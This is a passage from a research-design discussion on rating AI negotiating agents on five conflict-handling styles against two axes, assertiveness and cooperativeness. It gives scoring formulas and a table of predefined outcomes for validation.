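The researchers should test the prediction on a new kind of conflict and on models from developers they left out when fitting the equation. The styles are also most likely to be useful in this test, because an agent's past price concessions may do little to predict whether it will raise the soil risk.

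### Three possible results

The five styles also have to improve on the two axes. From the four corner styles, a researcher can calculate

assertiveness = (competing + collaborating − avoiding − accommodating) / 4

cooperativeness = (collaborating + accommodating − competing − avoiding) / 4.

The five scores contain three pieces of information that the two coordinates don't: the average of the corner styles, the difference between the two pairs of opposite corners, and the compromising score. For example, an agent that looks for trades but drops any subject that meets resistance might score 5 on collaborating and avoiding and 1 on competing and accommodating. Both its coordinates would be zero, the same as for an agent that scores 3 on every style. If the two agents behave differently in new negotiations, the five styles contain information that is missing from the axes.

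Researchers should fix the rules before they collect any data:

| Result | Evidence required | How to describe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Five styles recovered | Each style agrees across methods more than different styles do, across or within methods, and the three extra pieces of information improve predictions | Five separate scores |
| Two dimensions suffice | Both coordinates agree across methods and improve on past concessions, but the extra information adds nothing useful | Assertiveness and cooperativeness on continuous scales |
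| Neither | The coordinates don't agree across methods, or neither they nor the styles improve on past concessions | Concessions, trades and withdrawals, reported by role and opponent |

They should also decide in advance how large an improvement would be useful, for example five percentage points of explained variation. If the interval for the improvement runs from zero to fifteen points, the study had too few models to tell whether two dimensions suffice. With the models now available, that may be the most likely result for compromising, because only fairly small differences distinguish it from collaborating.
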